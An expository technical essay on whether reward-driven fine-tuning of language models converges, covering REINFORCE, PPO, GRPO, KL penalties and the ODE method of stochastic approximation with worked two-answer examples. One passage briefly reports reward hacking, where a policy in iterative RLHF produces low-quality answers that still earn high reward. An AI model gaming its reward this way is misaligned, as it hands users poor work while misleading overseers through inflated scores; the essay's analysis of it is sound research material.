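# Whether noisy reward-driven policy updates converge, and where, in RLHF-style training

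## What does reward-based fine-tuning do, and what would it mean for it to converge?

Reward-based fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model. The model writes answers to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a numerical reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. Developers use this stage to make models follow instructions and to improve them at tasks such as mathematics and programming. The training takes many small random steps, and stochastic approximation is the mathematical theory of whether such processes settle down, and where.

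A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The model produces an answer by drawing one token after another, and the probability of the answer is the product of the tokens' probabilities. So for every prompt $x$, the model defines a probability distribution over answers $y$. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems on rewards, this distribution is called the policy and written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters, its adjustable numbers.

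One round of training draws a batch of prompts, samples answers from the current policy, scores them, and shifts $\theta$ a little toward the answers that scored well. The next round samples from the changed policy. This is the main difference from ordinary supervised training, where the examples stay the same. As a result, an answer that the policy has stopped producing can no longer earn a reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), for example, trains a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 sampled answers per question, a step size of one millionth, and a single update after each round of sampling. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 82.9% to 88.2%.

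### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second neural network that predicts human preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had contractors rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. They then trained a reward model $r(x,y)$ so that the difference between two answers' scores gives the log-odds that a person prefers one to the other. Each training episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one score.

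Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic checker. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, gave 10 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, on roughly 30,000 prompts in mathematics and exact instruction following. For math word problems, the checker extracts the final number from the answer and compares it with the known solution.

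A reward model can score any text, but it estimates which responses people prefer, and people disagree about that. In Ouyang et al., contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data about 70% of the time. A checker covers far fewer tasks and also makes mistakes, often mundane ones. *Tulu 3* reports that extracting answers more leniently could raise measured scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points, because models had written answers in an unexpected format.

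### The update: REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO

The basic update is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, defined for networks with random outputs. In the notation used here, a sampled answer $y$ with reward $r$ changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

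The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of $y$ fastest. The step size $\eta$ scales the update. The baseline $b$ does not depend on the sampled answer. The difference $r-b$ is called the advantage, and it is positive when the answer's reward is above the baseline and negative when it is below.

Williams proved that the average of this update is $\eta$ times the gradient of expected reward. Averaging over answers multiplies each term by $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and $\pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta = \nabla \pi_\theta$. The reward part therefore becomes $\nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$, which is the gradient of expected reward. The baseline part becomes $b\,\nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is zero because probabilities always sum to one. The baseline therefore changes the variance of the update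 but not its average. The usual choice is the expected reward for the prompt. Williams had already noted that the variance-minimising baseline is a different quantity and harder to estimate, so *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) is not quite right in general when it gives the expected reward as the baseline with the least variance. The two-answer prompt below gives a case where the two differ.

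REINFORCE uses each batch of answers once and then discards it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which takes several steps on the same batch. Because the policy changes between steps, PPO weights each sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It also clips that ratio to an interval such as 0.8 to 1.2, so that moving the ratio further brings no improvement in the objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without clipping or any other restraint. PPO also trains a critic, another network that predicts the expected reward, and uses its prediction as the baseline.

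For a language model the critic is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath*, does without one. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, finds the mean $m$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of their rewards, and computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma},$$

then assigns $A_i$ to every token of answer $i$. For a reward of 1 or 0 and a success probability $p$, Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out what this amounts to: a right answer gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. On a prompt that the model solves one time in ten, a success counts +3 and a failure −1/3. At nine in ten the sizes swap. A group in which every answer earns the same reward teaches nothing, and this is common on hard prompts: at a success rate of 1%, a group of 64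 contains no right answer about 53% of the time.

Most of these methods also charge the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over answers that the policy itself produces:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

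Training then maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence. If a policy always gives an answer that the reference model gave one time in a hundred, its divergence is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.46 points of reward. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted the penalty from the reward token by token, and *DeepSeekMath* added it directly to the loss.

### Average direction plus noise

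All of these updates fit, at least approximately, one template:

$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n + \eta_n\,\bigl[\,h(\theta_n) + \xi_{n+1}\,\bigr].$$

Here $h(\theta)$, the mean field, is the average update direction at parameters $\theta$, and the noise $\xi$ is the sampled update's deviation from that average. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) splits the update this way for a related method in which a model trains on its own samples, and assumes that the noise averages to zero given the current parameters.

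The methods differ in $h$. For REINFORCE, $h$ is the gradient of expected reward. GRPO divides each prompt's contribution by the standard deviation of its rewards, which gives very easy and very hard prompts more weight than expected reward alone would. Its group mean also includes the answer's own reward, so the baseline is not strictly independent of the answer. With 64 answers, subtracting that mean shrinks the average update by one part in 64 and leaves its direction unchanged. A KL penalty adds $-\beta\,\nabla \text{KL}$. PPO doesn't fit this form as well, because its later steps on a batch depend on the policy that produced the samples as well as on the current one. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* also describes plain gradient steps in its equation but used AdamW, which rescales every step using running averages of earlier gradients.

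Williams listed three sources of randomness, which here are the choice of prompts, the choice of answers, and the reward for a given answer. Suppose a budget of $B$ answers is split across $B/m$ prompts, with $m$ answers each. The variance of the averaged update is then $(m V_b + V_w)/B$, where $V_b$ measures how much the average direction differs between prompts and $V_w$ measures how much single answers scatter within one prompt. Adding answers to the same prompts reduces only the $V_w$ term. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) estimated the variance at successive checkpoints of a run and found it consistently higher with eight answers per prompt than with one, for the same total number of answers. GRPO needs a group of answers to each prompt to compute its baseline, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that practitioners often run it with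 far more answers per prompt than other methods.

Only some reward errors are noise. A frozen reward model returns the same score for the same answer every time. If that score is too high, more sampling won't average the error away, so the error belongs in $h$. A flaky unit test, by contrast, might fail a correct program on one run and pass it on the next. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes a checker by how often it rejects right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Even when a checker's mistakes are random, their average effect goes into $h$, and only the scatter around that average goes into $\xi$.

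### Four meanings of "converge"

People say that a training run has converged when they mean rather different things:

- The average direction $h(\theta_n)$ shrinks to zero.
- The expected reward levels off.
- The policy stops changing, so that every answer's probability approaches a limit.
- The parameters stop changing, so that $\theta_n$ approaches a finite point.

If the prompts and the reward function are fixed, the policy converges when the parameters do, and the average reward converges when the policy does. The converse need not hold. For example, the average reward can level off while the policy is still changing, because probability can shift between two answers that earn the same reward. *Tulu 3* reports a similar result in its mathematics runs, where moving further from the reference model did not necessarily increase the reward.

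A shrinking gradient does not by itself show that training is approaching a good policy. In *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, Suk and Duan (2026) show that for right-or-wrong rewards, the gradient on a prompt with success probability $J$ equals $J(1-J)$ times the difference between an average over right answers and an average over wrong ones. If these averages are bounded, the gradient is tiny both when the policy nearly always succeeds and when it nearly always fails. They point out that much of the earlier convergence theory for this kind of training bounds only the size of the gradient.

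Step-size schedules can mislead as well. GRPO runs typically use a cosine schedule, which lowers $\eta$ as training goes on. If $\eta$ falls to almost nothing, the parameters will stop wherever they happen to be. (The conditions on steps and noise that separate real settling from this kind of halt belong to the theory of the ODE method.)

### A prompt with two answers

The smallest useful model has one prompt and two possible answers, a right one with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0. A single parameter $\theta$, the logit, is the log-odds of the right answer, so its probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient of the log-probability is $1-p$ for the right answer and $-p$ for the wrong one. REINFORCE with any baseline $b$ then has the average direction

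$$p\,(1-b)(1-p) + (1-p)(0-b)(-p) = p(1-p).$$

The baseline doesn't change the average update, but it does affect the noise. If the baseline is the mean reward, $b=p$, a right answer moves the logit by $\eta(1-p)^2$ and a wrong one moves it by $\eta p^2$. If $b=1-p$, both move it by $\eta p(1-p)$, so there is no noise. The mean reward is therefore not the least noisy baseline here.

Now remove the noise and follow the average. For small steps the logit after $n$ of them satisfies $2\theta + 2\sinh\theta \approx \eta n$, starting from even odds. GRPO with large groups and no KL penalty has the average direction $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ instead, which gives $4\sinh(\theta/2) \approx \eta n$. At a step size of 0.1 the two methods need roughly these numbers of steps:

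| Probability of the right answer | Logit | Steps with REINFORCE | Steps with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 130 | 53 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 1,080 | 200 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 10,100 | 630 |

The gradient shrinks, the reward approaches 1, and the policy approaches one that always gives the right answer. The logit, however, goes to infinity, because late in training the REINFORCE steps shrink like $1/n$, and the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without bound, though slowly. GRPO reaches any given success rate sooner, and its logit also goes to infinity.

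The same holds with more than two answers. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that for any policy that applies a softmax to a table of logits, the best policy is deterministic, and reaching it means sending parameters to infinity. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) adds that, outside degenerate cases, the objective has no stationary point at finite parameter values, so it makes more sense to look for an endpoint among the probabilities. However, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that adding a bonus for randomness to the objective keeps every answer's probability positive in the limit, so the differences between logits stay finite. Suk and Duan observe that in real networks, weight decay and gradient clipping also keep the parameters within a bounded region.

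The calculation did not depend on the rewarded answer being right. If the wrong answer were rewarded instead, the policy would converge to it at the same speed, with an equally smooth reward curve. Practitioners know this and use checkpoints from before the end of a run. The *Tulu 3* team did so for every final model, after seeing that policies that moved further from their starting point usually had lower average benchmark scores. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a loop in which developers retrain the reward model on the policy's own outputs, but the policy still ends up producing low-quality answers that receive high reward, a case of reward hacking.

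That leaves two questions, and answering the first does not answer the second. Does training settle? And on what?

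## How does the ODE method replace noisy updates with a differential equation?

Take the update $\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n + \eta_n[h(\theta_n) + \xi_{n+1}]$ and delete the noise $\xi$. What remains is Euler's method, the simplest numerical recipe for solving the ordinary differential equation (ODE)

$$\dot\theta = h(\theta),$$

where the dot denotes rate of change over time. Euler's method takes a short step in the direction $h(\theta)$, evaluates $h$ again at the new point, and repeats. The ODE method relies on the fact that small errors with zero average barely disturb this procedure. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the noisy run ends up where the ODE would allow it to end up, and one can look for possible endpoints by studying an equation with no randomness in it.

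### From dose-finding to differential equations

The subject began with a problem about experiments. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, wanted the level $x$ at which an experiment's average response $M(x)$ equals a target $\alpha$, when the experimenter sees only single noisy responses $y$. Their rule is

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \eta_n(\alpha - y_n).$$

One of their applications is a test in which each subject either responds to a dose or doesn't. To find the dose at which half of all subjects respond, the experimenter lowers the dose by $\eta_n/2$ after each response and raises it by $\eta_n/2$ after each non-response. They proved that with steps like $1/n$, the mean squared distance from the target dose goes to zero.

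The proof in their paper tracks the expected squared error from one step to the next, using the fact that $M$ lies below the target on one side of the solution and above it on the other. It doesn't use a differential equation. This approach works well for a single parameter with one solution, but less well for many parameters with several points where the updates could settle.

The ODE method came from control engineering. In 1970, Lennart Ljung was simulating self-learning classifiers, and some runs converged while others diverged for no clear reason. Ljung (1986) recalls in *This Week's Citation Classic* that the explanation lay in how a certain function changed sign around the expected endpoint. Ljung went on to develop a general proof, and the journal article appeared in 1977.

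An earlier version, Ljung (1976), in *Analysis of Recursive Stochastic Algorithms*, allows the data to depend on the parameters that the algorithm is adjusting. An adaptive controller has this feature, since its current settings affect the measurements it will learn from next. So does a language model that trains on its own answers. The heuristic argument is short. Over a stretch of updates in which $\theta$ hardly moves,

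$$\theta_{n+k} \approx \theta_n + h(\theta_n)\sum_{i=n}^{n+k-1}\eta_i + \sum_{i=n}^{n+k-1}\eta_i\,\xi_{i+1}.$$

The errors in the last sum mostly cancel. The other sum is an Euler step for the ODE, and its length is the total of the step sizes. Time in the ODE therefore corresponds to the summed step size rather than the number of updates. A hundred updates at $\eta = 0.01$ cover as much ODE time as ten at $\eta = 0.1$.

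A 1978 book by Harold Kushner and Dean Clark then separated the probabilistic part of the argument from the dynamics. Benaim (1996), in *A Dynamical System Approach to Stochastic Approximations*, restates their main assumptions, which are that the parameters stay bounded and that the accumulated noise over any window of fixed ODE time eventually becomes negligible. Neither assumption involves a probability distribution. The argument uses probability theory only to check that they hold for almost every run, and the rest of it concerns a single, fixed sequence of numbers.

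### The theorem and what each condition does

The modern version has four conditions and is close to the one in *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (Borkar and Meyn, 2000).

- The steps satisfy $\sum_n \eta_n = \infty$ and $\sum_n \eta_n^2 < \infty$.
- The noise is a martingale difference sequence, $\mathbb{E}[\xi_{n+1} \mid \text{past}] = 0$, with variance $\mathbb{E}[\|\xi_{n+1}\|^2 \mid \text{past}] \le C(1+\|\theta_n\|^2)$.
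- The mean field is Lipschitz: $\|h(\theta)-h(\theta')\| \le L\|\theta-\theta'\|$ for some constant $L$.
- The parameters stay bounded: $\sup_n\|\theta_n\| < \infty$ with probability one.

Then, with probability one, $\theta_n$ approaches an internally chain transitive set of the ODE (defined below). If the ODE has a stable rest point $\theta^*$ that attracts every solution, that set contains only $\theta^*$, so $\theta_n \to \theta^*$.

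Because the step sizes sum to infinity, the run can travel any distance. If $\eta_n = 1/n^2$ instead, the step sizes sum to about 1.64, so a run whose updates have size at most 1 can never get further than about 1.64 from its start, even if the rest point is farther away.

The finite sum of squares makes the noise die out. If the errors have variance 1, the accumulated noise $\sum_i \eta_i\xi_{i+1}$ has variance $\sum_i \eta_i^2$. For $\eta_n = 1/n$ that total is again 1.64, while for $\eta_n = 1/\sqrt n$ it grows without bound. Steps of $n^{-c}$ therefore satisfy both requirements when $c$ is above 0.5 and at most 1. The requirement on squares is stricter than necessary, though. What matters is the noise within a window, and with $1/\sqrt n$ steps that also goes to zero. Benaim needs only $\sum_n \eta_n^{1+q/2} < \infty$ when the updates have bounded moments of order $q$ and the samples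 are independent, so a bounded fourth moment is enough for $1/\sqrt n$. (A constant step size leaves the run jittering around a rest point.)

The martingale condition requires the error in each update to average zero given everything so far, which makes errors cancel over many updates. The size of the error can still depend on the current parameters. Fresh prompts and answers from the current policy satisfy the condition because $h$ is defined as the average over those draws. A systematic error violates the condition and changes the ODE itself.

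The Lipschitz condition limits how fast $h$ can change from one point to another. It ensures that the ODE has exactly one solution from each starting point, and it limits how fast nearby solutions can separate.

Boundedness keeps the run in a region where the other estimates apply. It is usually the hardest condition to establish, and Borkar and Meyn call it a bottleneck in many practical cases. Unlike the other conditions, it is a property of the run itself, so nobody can check it just from the step sizes and the formula for $h$.

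### Why the noise disappears

The proof compares two curves. The first, $\bar\theta(t)$, is a continuous path made by placing each $\theta_n$ at its ODE time $t_n = \eta_0 + \dots + \eta_{n-1}$ and joining neighbouring points with straight lines. The second, $\phi(t)$, is the solution of the ODE started at $\theta_n$ at time $t_n$. Borkar, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, call this second curve the re-started ODE because the comparison starts again from the run's current position.

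As the step sizes shrink, a window of fixed length $T$ covers more updates the later it begins. With $1/n$ steps, a window of length 1 covers about 1,700 updates if it begins at update 1,000, and about 1.7 million if it begins at update 1,000,000. Later windows therefore average over far more samples, each with a much smaller weight.

To make this precise, let $M_n = \sum_{i<n}\eta_i\xi_{i+1}$. When one squares a difference $M_m - M_n$ and takes the average, the cross terms vanish, because each error has zero mean given the earlier ones. While the run stays in a bounded region, the noise variance is at most some $\sigma^2$, so

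$$\mathbb{E}\|M_m - M_n\|^2 \le \sigma^2\sum_{i\ge n}\eta_i^2 \longrightarrow 0.$$

The martingale convergence theorem gives a stronger result, that $M_n$ converges to a finite random value with probability one. The noise accumulated over the window is a difference between two values of $M_n$, so it goes to zero as the window moves later.

There is also a discretisation error, because Euler's method holds $h$ fixed during each step. It shrinks with the step size. Let $\varepsilon_n$ be a bound on both errors together. Subtracting the ODE's integral equation from the run's gives

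$$\|\bar\theta(t)-\phi(t)\| \le \varepsilon_n + L\int_{t_n}^{t}\|\bar\theta(s)-\phi(s)\|\,ds.$$

The gap appears on both sides, because an early gap makes the two curves follow slightly different directions later. Grönwall's inequality bounds the result of this feedback:

$$\|\bar\theta(t)-\phi(t)\| \le \varepsilon_n e^{LT} \quad\text{for } t_n \le t \le t_n+T.$$

Since $T$ is fixed and $\varepsilon_n \to 0$, the gap over the whole window goes to zero.

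The bound would be useless over an infinite window because $e^{LT}$ grows without limit. Borkar and Meyn avoid this problem when there is one globally attracting rest point $\theta^*$. They choose a finite $T$ long enough that every ODE solution from the bounded region comes within $\delta/2$ of $\theta^*$ by time $T$. Once the approximation error is also below $\delta/2$, the run ends each window within $\delta$ of $\theta^*$. Stability means that an ODE solution starting that close stays close, so the run also stays close throughout the next window. Since $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small, the run converges to $\theta^*$.

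### Where a run can end up

Without a globally attracting rest point, the restarts can affect where the run ends up. The run follows one ODE solution for a while, then shifts to a neighbouring one, and repeats this forever with smaller and smaller shifts. It can therefore end up at points where no single solution would.

Internally chain transitive sets describe the possible long-term behavior of such a run. Such a set is closed and bounded, and ODE solutions that start in it stay in it, both forward and backward in time. In addition, for any two points in the set, any tolerance $\delta$ and any duration $T$, one can get from the first point to the second by following the ODE for at least $T$, jumping by less than $\delta$, following the ODE again for at least $T$, and repeating this finitely many times, without leaving the set. A single rest point and a closed orbit are both examples. A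 run that settles onto a closed orbit circulates indefinitely, taking more and more updates per lap as the steps shrink.

Benaim gives the example of a point that moves anticlockwise on a circle, at a speed that is zero at angles $0$ and $\pi$ and positive everywhere else. Every solution of this ODE either stays at one of the two rest points or approaches one without passing it. But an arbitrarily small push takes the point past the rest point, and the flow then carries it to the next one. The whole circle is therefore internally chain transitive, although no solution goes all the way round it.

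The same paper proves that, under the Kushner–Clark assumptions, the limit set of a run is connected and internally chain recurrent, which is an equivalent description. Conversely, it proves that for every such set, there are perturbations that satisfy the assumptions and make the run approach the entire set. So the theorem can't be sharpened without further assumptions about the noise, the steps or the ODE. For example, if the step size shrinks fast enough relative to the rate at which nearby ODE solutions separate, the run almost surely ends up following one true solution. *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms* (Benaïm, 1999) treats the subject at length.

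A gradient field behaves much better. Suppose $h = \nabla J$ for some objective $J$, such as expected reward minus a KL penalty. Along any ODE solution,

$$\frac{d}{dt}J(\theta(t)) = \|\nabla J(\theta(t))\|^2 \ge 0,$$

and the objective rises strictly except at critical points, where the gradient is zero. A closed orbit would have to return to its starting height after climbing the whole way round. Small slips can lose a little height, but if the critical points have only finitely many different values of $J$, slips below some size can't undo the climb between one value and the next. Bounded runs then have only critical points as limits. If the critical points are also isolated from one another, the run converges to a single one, because the limit set is connected.

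The average REINFORCE update is a gradient by construction. This is less obvious for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. But with right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, a prompt with success probability $J$ contributes $\nabla J/\sqrt{J(1-J)}$, which is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt J$. So GRPO without a penalty or clipping also climbs an objective, though not expected reward, and cycles are also impossible. The argument fails when two models train against each other, because they may have no common objective to climb.

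A critical point need not be the best policy, or even a maximum. If the critical points form a continuous curve, the theorem allows the parameters to drift along it.

### Will the run stay bounded?

Borkar and Meyn's main contribution was a way to deduce boundedness from an ODE as well. Their test looks at the mean field from very far away. For a large number $r$, define

$$h_r(\theta) = \frac{h(r\theta)}{r}, \qquad h_\infty(\theta) = \lim_{r\to\infty}h_r(\theta).$$

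Suppose the conditions on $h$, the step sizes and the noise hold. If the limit $h_\infty$ exists and the origin is an asymptotically stable rest point of the "ODE at infinity", $\dot\theta = h_\infty(\theta)$, then the parameters stay bounded with probability one.

If the run is at a large distance $r$ from the origin, dividing all positions by $r$ puts it at distance 1. The rescaled mean field is $h_r$, which is close to $h_\infty$, and bounded forces become negligible after the division. The ODE at infinity brings every point at distance 1 to within, say, distance 1/4 of the origin in some fixed time. The rescaled noisy run nearly follows this ODE, so the original run's distance from the origin falls by at least half in that time. The ODE time needed for this halving doesn't depend on how far out the run is.

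The test is easy for a linear mean field $h(\theta) = A\theta + b$. The constant disappears, leaving $h_\infty(\theta) = A\theta$, and the run passes if all eigenvalues of $A$ have negative real part. Much of classical reinforcement learning has this linear form. For example, *New Versions of Gradient Temporal Difference Learning* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2021) uses the Borkar–Meyn theorem to prove convergence for methods that estimate how much reward a fixed policy will collect.

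However, those same applications often break the martingale condition. An agent moving through an environment sees a state that depends on the state before it, so the error in one update helps to predict the error in the next. If the states form a Markov chain, meaning that the next state depends on the past only through the present one, the noise is called Markovian. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise*, extend the Borkar–Meyn theorem to this case. They write each update as $H(\theta_n, Y_{n+1})$, where $Y$ is the Markov chain, and define $h(\theta)$ as the average of $H(\theta,Y)$ under the chain's long-run distribution. In place of zero-mean errors at every step, they require

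$$\eta_n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(g(Y_i)-\mathbb{E}[g(Y)]\bigr)\to 0$$

for several functions $g$, including the update at each fixed $\theta$. For $1/n$ steps this is the law of large numbers. In other words, single errors may be predictable as long as the long-run averages come out right. The parameters then stay bounded and approach a bounded invariant set of the ODE.

Earlier extensions needed stronger conditions. One required the scaled updates to be stable under every possible noise value. Borkar, Chen and colleagues required a bounded eighth moment, whereas Liu and colleagues can use a second moment or, by another route, no moment condition of that type. The conclusion is limited, however, because convergence with probability one doesn't guarantee that the average of $\theta_n^2$ stays bounded. Borkar and colleagues construct a one-parameter example with Markovian noise and $h(\theta) =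 -\theta$ in which $\theta_n \to 0$ with probability one, but rare excursions are so large that the average of $\theta_n^2$ goes to infinity.

The extension probably helps less with fine-tuning a language model than its title might suggest. When the prompts and answers are fresh at every step, the errors already have zero conditional mean. Liu and colleagues also assume that, for a fixed value of $Y$, the update is Lipschitz continuous in the parameters. If $Y$ is the random number that selects an answer, a tiny parameter change can switch the selected answer from wrong to right, making the update jump. Averaging removes the jump from $h$, so it doesn't violate the assumptions of the martingale version of the theorem. Both versions require the ODE at infinity to be stable, which may not hold for a softmax policy.

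### A two-answer prompt with a KL penalty

Return to the two-answer prompt and add a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. Write $z$ for the logit, $p$ for the probability of the right answer, and $z_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ for their values under the reference model. The objective is

$$J(z) = p - \beta\left[p\log\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\right].$$

The derivative of the bracket with respect to $p$ is $z - z_{\text{ref}}$, and $dp/dz = p(1-p)$. Hence the mean field is

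$$h(z) = p(1-p)\,[\,1-\beta(z-z_{\text{ref}})\,].$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is never zero at a finite logit, so the only rest point is $z^* = z_{\text{ref}} + 1/\beta$. If $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, then $z_{\text{ref}} \approx -1.39$, $z^* \approx 0.61$, and the policy rests at $p \approx 0.65$. The penalty keeps the logit finite, but this policy, which is the best trade-off under the objective, still gives the wrong answer about a third of the time.

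Individual updates still move the logit at the rest point. If we subtract the penalty from each sampled answer's reward and use no baseline, a right answer moves the logit up by $0.14\eta$ and a wrong one moves it down by $0.27\eta$. Right answers are about twice as common, so these moves cancel on average, but the run can settle only because the step size shrinks.

The conditions of the theorem hold. We can choose the step sizes, and $\eta_n = 1/n$ works. The answers are fresh draws from the current policy, so the noise has zero conditional mean. The penalty on a rare answer grows without limit as that answer gets rarer, but only in proportion to $|z|$, while the answer's probability falls like $e^{-|z|}$, so the mean square of the update stays below 0.15 at every logit. The same exponential decay keeps the slope of $h$ to at most 0.13 in size, so $h$ is Lipschitz. And $h$ is positive below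 $z^*$ and negative above it, so every ODE solution converges to $z^*$.

That leaves boundedness, and here the Borkar–Meyn test fails. The mean field always points toward the rest point, but it almost disappears far away:

| Logit $z$ | Probability of the right answer | Mean field $h(z)$ |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | +0.00024 |
| −5 | 0.007 | +0.019 |
| −1.39 | 0.20 | +0.16 |
| 0.61 | 0.65 | 0 |
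| 5 | 0.993 | −0.015 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | −0.00021 |

So $h(rz)/r \to 0$ for every $z$, and the ODE at infinity is $\dot z = 0$. The test fails because it requires the origin to attract other points, and nothing moves under this equation. Borkar and Meyn also offer a weaker condition for cases where the limit $h_\infty$ doesn't exist. It requires solutions that start at any large distance $r$ from the origin to return to within $r/2$ in some fixed time. That fails too, because the return time grows roughly like $e^r$. Going from $z = 10$ to $z = 9$ takes about 3,100 units of ODE time, or 31,000 updates at a step size of 0.1.

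The test fails because a perturbation can satisfy Kushner and Clark's condition on noise and still drive the logit to infinity. One example is a small deterministic push of $1/\sqrt t$ added to the ODE. Its total effect over a window of fixed length goes to zero as $t$ grows, as the condition requires, but almost no force opposes it when the logit is large. Boundedness therefore has to come from the particular noise that sampling produces.

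The squared-error argument of Robbins and Monro supplies it. (Their theorems don't apply directly, since they assume bounded observations and, in one version, a mean response that never turns back toward its target.) Write $g_n$ for the sampled update, whose average is $h(z_n)$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[(z_{n+1}-z^*)^2 \mid \text{past}] = (z_n-z^*)^2 + 2\eta_n(z_n-z^*)h(z_n) + \eta_n^2\,\mathbb{E}[g_n^2 \mid \text{past}].$$

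The middle term is never positive, because $h$ points toward $z^*$. The last term is below $0.15\,\eta_n^2$, so with $1/n$ steps the last terms sum to less than 0.25 over the whole run. The squared distance plus the unused part of that 0.25 therefore never rises on average. By the supermartingale convergence theorem, a non-negative quantity with this property converges with probability one, so the logit stays bounded. All four conditions now hold, so $p$ converges to 0.65 from any starting logit.

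Alternatively, one can add weight decay so that the problem passes the test. This adds a term $-\lambda z$ to the mean field, and the term doesn't shrink as $z$ moves away from the origin. The ODE at infinity becomes $\dot z = -\lambda z$, and all its solutions converge to the origin. But weight decay also shifts the rest point slightly, from $p = 0.65$ to about $0.64$ at $\lambda = 0.01$.

The step sizes $\eta_n = 1/n$ and $\eta_n = n^{-0.6}$ both satisfy the theorem's conditions, but they lead to very different speeds. Starting from the reference model, the ODE needs about 19.5 units of time to reach $p = 0.6$. The steps add up to that much after about 160 million updates with $\eta_n = 1/n$, and after about 215 updates with $\eta_n = n^{-0.6}$.

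A single logit also meets the proof's conditions unusually easily. Suppose the logit is instead a product of two weights, $z = \theta_1\theta_2$, as in a tiny two-layer network. By the chain rule, the mean field becomes $h(z)$ times the vector $(\theta_2, \theta_1)$. It is no longer globally Lipschitz, because each weight multiplies the other's gradient, but it is Lipschitz on any bounded region, which is enough for the proof if the run stays bounded. The critical points are no longer isolated either, since they consist of the origin and the curve $\theta_1\theta_2 = z^*$. The objective takes only two values on them, 0.39 at the origin and 0.41 on the curve, so a bounded run still approaches critical points. Because its limit set is connected, the run approaches either the origin or some part of the curve. Every point on the curve gives the same policy, with $p \approx 0.65$, so if the run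 approaches the curve, the policy converges whether or not the weights do.

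## Can noisy updates settle on a worse answer when the reward is correct?

When the updates climb an objective, the ODE method shows that they can only end at rest points, some of which are bad policies. On the two-answer prompt without a KL penalty, the mean field $p(1-p)$ is zero at both $p=1$ and $p=0$, where the policy always gives the wrong answer. The rest point at $p=0$ is unstable, because the mean field increases $p$ whenever it is slightly above 0. Sampling noise can push the parameters away from such points, but whether it does depends on how much noise remains near them.

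### Unstable points and persistent noise

Take the equation $\dot x = x$, which has an unstable rest point at zero. With steps of $1/n$ the noisy version is $x_{n+1} = x_n + (x_n + \xi_{n+1})/n$. Dividing by $n+1$ and adding up the steps gives

$$\frac{x_n}{n} = x_1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{\xi_{i+1}}{i(i+1)}.$$

The sum converges to a random number. If the right-hand side has a nonzero limit, $x_n$ grows in proportion to $n$. The run can end at zero only if the infinite sum equals exactly $-x_1$. This has probability zero if a coin flip decides whether each error is $+1$ or $-1$. Without noise, a run that starts at zero stays there.

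Pemantle (1990), in *Nonconvergence to Unstable Points in Urn Models and Stochastic Approximations*, proved this for general smooth mean fields in any number of dimensions, with steps of order $1/n$. The result covers saddle points, where the ODE moves toward the rest point along some directions and away from it along others. It requires the noise to be "sufficiently omnidirectional". Brandière and Duflo (1996), in *Les algorithmes stochastiques contournent-ils les pièges ?* ("Do stochastic algorithms get around traps?"), needed noise only in the directions along which the ODE moves away from the rest point, because the ODE cancels noise along the others.

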